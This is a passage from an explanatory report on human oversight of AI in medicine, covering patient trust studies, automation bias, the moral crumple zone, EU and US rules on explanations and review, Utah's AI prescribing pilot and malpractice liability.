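Participants trusted the decision least when the physician saw an AI-suggested diagnosis alongside the images. When she made her own assessment before seeing the suggestion, they trusted the decision about as much as one made without AI. They trusted physicians who used AI-highlighted features more than those who used no AI, although the first experiment had found no such difference. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice changed less, and no use of AI lowered it significantly compared with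 using no AI.

These objections were mild, since average trust stayed above the middle of the scale in every group. The participants averaged about 25 years old, and many were employees studying part-time. Real glaucoma patients are usually much older and have more at stake. The stories also left out whether the physician and the AI agreed, which would probably matter to a real patient.

Many participants feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, so their objection was partly about outcomes. Wrong advice does mislead physicians, but it is still unclear whether answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects them. A hospital could respect the preference for this order, but it shouldn't tell patients that it makes their diagnosis safer unless it has evidence.

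Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which the public preferred accuracy to explainability for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but put more weight on explainability in criminal justice. This suggests that some patients would accept an unexplained decision if they believed it was more likely to be right.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The title compares these people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although a car's crumple zone protects the human driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had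 to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and much of the discussion afterwards concerned their mistakes rather than the automation that had left them unprepared.

A radiologist could also be blamed for an AI's mistake that she had little chance of catching. Suppose a hospital installs an AI system, doubles the number of scans she must sign and gives her 20 seconds for each. If she misses a tumour that the AI also missed, hers is the name on the report. An explanation may make her position worse, because a record that she saw a heat map over the wrong part of the lung will make it seem that she had all she needed to notice the mistake, although experiments suggest that most clinicians would have missed it too.

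Elish's argument shows that responsibility should match control, not that clinicians should give up the final decision. If the hospital leaves the decision with the radiologist but changes nothing else, it mainly determines who gets blamed. It would have to give her enough time to examine the scans, tell her about the system's known weaknesses and support her if she overrules it in good faith. It should also answer for its own choice of system and workload.

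### Oversight by the institution

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask. These policies then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human check instead of fixing or rejecting the system.

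The evidence from medicine largely supports his premise. The biased models in Jabbour's experiment misled clinicians even with heat maps, and planted errors misled physicians trained in evaluating AI. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) raises the same concern about the World Health Organization's principle that humans should stay in "full control" of medical decisions. If practitioners defer to an AI despite having reasons to doubt it, their oversight can become a formality.

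If a hospital would reject a system that worked alone, and accepts it only because a doctor will review its output, the review has to be good enough to make the system acceptable. Physicians caught a third of CORA's errors. That may be better than no review, but it may not be enough, especially if the doctor also rejects good advice.

Green would move much of the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the case before the agency could proceed. A hospital could similarly test its own clinicians with a mix of right and wrong advice before buying a system. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off.

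Institutions can also find errors that no individual would notice. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that clinicians' mistakes are mostly scattered, whereas an AI's tend to affect whole groups of patients wherever the model is used. A doctor who sees three elderly patients in a week is unlikely to realise that a model mistakes old age for pneumonia. A hospital that compares thousands of predictions with later diagnoses could spot the pattern, and analysts could use explanations to find its cause.

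But an audit can't show that a particular patient has just had a seizure, and its results may arrive months after the harm. Hospitals may also be reluctant to find fault with systems they have paid for. Someone who knows the patient still needs the power to intervene when the case requires it.

Routine screening scans are different because the patient's values rarely affect whether an image shows disease. If a good trial found that the AI made fewer serious errors alone than with a radiologist reviewing every image, the outcome argument would be a reason to let it work alone. A named physician could be responsible for the programme, and patients who objected could ask for a person to read their scans.

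## What the law requires of explanations and human review

As of early December 2026, none of the main EU or US rules in force requires an AI system to explain each recommendation to the clinician who receives it. But several assume that the clinician can understand the advice well enough to question it. US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it lets a clinician review the basis of its recommendations. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.

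| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to judge the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Adopted, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 | The people a hospital assigns to oversee the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A person who can intervene if the patient asks |
| US Cures Act exemption | In force | The clinician who receives the recommendation |
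| US rule on discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210 | Duties began in May 2025 | The hospital or practice |
| California's SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | The physician or other professional who decides on coverage |
| Utah's acne pilot | Running until October 2027 | A physician, at first before each prescription and later afterwards |

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a category that includes most diagnostic software. They also include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage and public bodies' decisions about who may receive healthcare services.

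Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it unsafe. They must also describe features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not seem to require a heat map or a list of influential variables. A system that showed only a probability could arguably comply if its instructions explained what the number meant and for which patients it was reliable.

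Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, but the Act does not specify how. A sentence in the manual might be enough, or regulators might expect a measure that works at the moment of decision, such as the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' second trial.

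Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The three articles are based on the assumptions that trained people with suitable tools can tell when to doubt an output, and that knowing about automation bias will help them resist it.

Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. However, the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient could use it to ask about a low priority given by a triage system, but not about a tumour missed by a diagnostic device.

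The hospital could probably satisfy Article 86 without reporting feature importance. It might tell the patient that the system rated him low priority and that the nurse agreed because his blood pressure and breathing were normal. This assumes that staff can accurately report how much the AI influenced them, which Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis studies give reason to doubt.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026 or August 2027, but the EU postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by the end of July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

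The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its start date did not change. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a patient can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the hospital needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

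In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it less certain that a hospital can avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. Banks used this score to decide whom to lend to. The Court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would be left unprotected, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

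The ruling was about contracts, not medicine, but the same reasoning could apply to a risk score that doctors nearly always follow. How much clinicians rely on an AI system would then matter legally. A court could not measure that reliance by counting how often doctors agreed with the score, since some would have reached the same conclusion alone. It would be hard to argue that the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment drew strongly on the AI, because even those who saw a single recommendation usually chose a different plan.

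In February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a technical description of every step would be enough.

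The Court suggested that the company could tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also said that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A believable reason for a score, written by a language model without access to how another model calculated it, would probably not meet that requirement, even if it helped the reader. The GDPR provides this information so that the person affected can challenge the decision. It therefore assumes that a patient can use an explanation, perhaps to notice that the system wrongly counted him as a smoker. It assumes much less about the clinician, except that a person who intervenes can properly reconsider the decision.

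### The American test for decision-support software

US law treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets each criterion.

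| To be exempt, the software must | Example that passes this part | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses one glucose result from a laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Use recognised medical information | Draws on clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies | Draws on sources that nobody can verify as accepted |
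| Support a health professional's judgement | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Gives advice directly to patients |
| Let the professional review the basis of its advice | Shows how a patient with kidney failure meets the criteria in a guideline | Advises on a decision that cannot wait |

The first part excludes from the exemption much of the software that researchers have tested on clinicians. A program that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray or melanoma in a photograph analyses a medical image, so it is a device whether or not it explains its output, for example with a heat map. Exempt software can use a radiologist's written report, which is medical information, but it cannot analyse the scan itself.

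The second part limits what else the software can use. The FDA accepts information that clinicians might discuss when making a decision about a patient, such as symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries. It also accepts less familiar information if well-understood sources support its relevance. Published evidence must be reliable and not leave out anything important.

To meet the third part of the test, the software must inform a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. The FDA prefers lists of options and considers that software giving one specific diagnosis or treatment fails this part. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes the test. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier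 antibiotics.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth part comes closest to requiring an explanation. The developer must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The wording concerns the developer's intent, not whether clinicians succeed in this review, although the FDA adds that some developers may need to test their software with users.

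The guidance recommends that the developer state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what data it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how it built the algorithm, what data it used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The display should give facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against information overload and suggests putting the details most relevant to the decision first.

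In the kidney failure example, the software lists treatment options, names the guidelines they come from and shows how the patient meets the criteria. A clinician can check this against the patient's chart, much as Fok and Weld's reader can trace a route through a maze. If a model was trained on thousands of records, there may be no guideline to cite. The information the FDA recommends providing about training data and study results then helps the clinician judge how reliable the software usually is, but not whether it is right about this patient.

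Clinicians also need time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA therefore holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth part. It cites automation bias as a reason, warning that clinicians may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from routine data may be exempt. Software that recommends treatment can pass if it is for chronic back pain, but not if it is for back pain after an accident.

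According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA previously placed this time limit under the third part of the test. Moving it changes little in practice, and the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Recommending vasopressor doses for sepsis would almost certainly count as supporting a time-critical decision.

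The test assumes that a clinician with enough time, training and information can judge a recommendation independently and will not rely mainly on the software. When one of these is missing, the software becomes a device and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but the law does not require a better explanation. The most dangerous systems can therefore be opaque if they pass the FDA's review, while exempt systems must show the basis for their recommendations because no regulator reviews them before sale.

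### Discrimination and insurers' decisions

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bans healthcare providers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule covers automated and non-automated tools, so it applies to paper risk charts as well as AI systems. Any provider that receives Medicare payments is covered. The rule began to apply on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), and was still in the federal code in February 2026.

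Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not require tools to provide explanations. It relies on providers being able to find out what goes into a tool, rather than on clinicians noticing bias in one patient's result.

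That could be difficult with images. The biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's experiment had learned to estimate age from X-rays, and even heat maps that highlighted bones did not measurably help clinicians resist its influence. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs would see "chest X-ray" and might not realise the model was using age. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would need to compare the model's errors across age groups to find the problem.

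Hospitals will also lose a source of information about predictive tools in late December 2026, when a new federal rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes a disclosure requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health technology, explains that since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, performance and known risks. Hospitals will still have to look for discriminatory tools, but they may have to bargain with vendors for the facts they need.

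California's SB 1120, which applies to insurers rather than treating clinicians, bans AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. Insurers can use AI in the process, but the software must consider information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

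The law does not require the software to explain its output to the reviewer. It assumes she will form her own opinion from the patient's record, which makes an explanation less necessary. But it sets no minimum time for her review. A reviewer who receives a file already marked "not necessary" could approve the denial after a glance, and it would be hard to prove that she had not considered the record.

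Other states are also regulating how insurers use AI, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes. In the first seven months of 2026, 22 states passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has taken almost the opposite approach to California's by letting an AI system start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a programme from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments through an app. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It does not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

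ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

After the first stage, physicians review the system as a whole rather than each decision. Safety then depends mainly on the narrow range of treatments and on physicians noticing patterns of error, not on whether they can judge an explanation in time to stop a bad prescription. This is close to the validation view, except that much of the testing takes place during use.

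The number of patients in each stage limits how low an error rate it can show. If the physician found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no serious errors among 500 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Nolla Health also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they saw each recommendation before deciding, some of that agreement may have come from following the AI.

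The pilot depends on a 12-month contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The contract does not endorse the technology, and it forbids the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed the FDA's permission. The system does not appear to qualify for the Cures Act exemption, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose, and the FDA counts that as analysing medical images.

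An older Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. In early November 2026, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to Tanner. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme because it believed a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

### A draft definition of meaningful review

In November 2026, Utah published draft legislation that would define human review much more strictly than the other laws do. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect and has the authority to reject it.

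The draft lists five arrangements that would not count:

- reviewing some of the AI's decisions but not all of them
- looking at a decision only once the patient has already received it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, without judging the advice itself
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

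Under this definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The later stages could continue only under a special agreement with the state, like the one Nolla Health already has. The last item on the list also applies to the radiologist with 20 seconds per scan, whose position resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. It partly resolves Green's complaint that human oversight can be a formality. The draft still relies on the assumption that a clinician with enough time and information can judge the output. But it makes those conditions part of the definition, so a hospital could not count a rushed signature as meaningful review.

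### Liability for following or overriding the AI

In a US malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonable clinician in the same field would have done. Following or overriding an AI system does not by itself determine whether the clinician was negligent.

If an AI recommends an unusual dose, a doctor generally faces less legal risk by giving the usual dose, even if the unusual one would have been better for the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. The incentive could reverse as AI becomes more common, because a reasonable doctor may eventually be expected to consult a well-tested system and take its warnings seriously.

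Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to claim compensation from the manufacturers of AI systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. This helps patients who cannot explain how an opaque system went wrong, and may make them less likely to sue only the clinician.

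### What mock jurors decided

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not similarly favour physicians who rejected the advice, even though those physicians provided standard care.

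Participants therefore seem to have given physicians credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice got credit for both, and those who rejected it got credit for neither.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a different situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In their main case, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Nonalgorithmic reports the share who sided with the patient:

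| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when she overrode a correct flag, but not if they were told the AI's false-alarm rate. That rate doesn't explain why the AI flagged the scan, and neither experiment tested whether showing jurors a heat map would make them more or less forgiving.

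A second study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, examined whether it matters if a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's flag. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. In experiments with clinicians, answering before seeing the AI's output made little difference to accuracy. A radiologist may still have a legal reason to read the scan first, because it seems to make her look more careful.

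These studies measure the opinions of people who read a short case alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, which can make a reasonable decision look careless.

### How liability could change reliance

Fear of liability could lead clinicians to follow the AI even when they doubt it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flag is a false alarm. If she overrides it and is wrong, she may be sued, with the flag as evidence against her. If she follows it and the patient turns out to be healthy, the usual result is another scan, which is much less likely to lead to a claim. If she followed every flag and half were false alarms, she would order one unnecessary follow-up for every real bleed. Her RAIR would rise and her RSR would fall, whatever explanation she saw.

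Liability could also discourage clinicians from using AI or following its advice. A doctor might avoid a system that leaves a permanent record of every warning she rejects, or ignore good but unusual advice because ordinary treatment is easier to defend. None of these experiments measured whether clinicians behave in these ways. Their behavior would depend on what they believe about the law as well as on the law itself.

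Utah's draft law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, provided that the system had shown nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers. If a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system could be sued for malpractice just as a healthcare provider could.

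The presumption covers clinicians who follow wrong advice, so it may encourage them to follow advice in general. But an explanation could take away this protection. A doctor who saw only a pneumonia score could say that nothing on the screen had revealed the mistake, but if the score came with a heat map that highlighted bones, the patient's lawyer could argue that the mistake was plainly visible. A jury would then have to decide what a reasonable clinician would have noticed, and its answer could be very different from the one in Jabbour's experiment.
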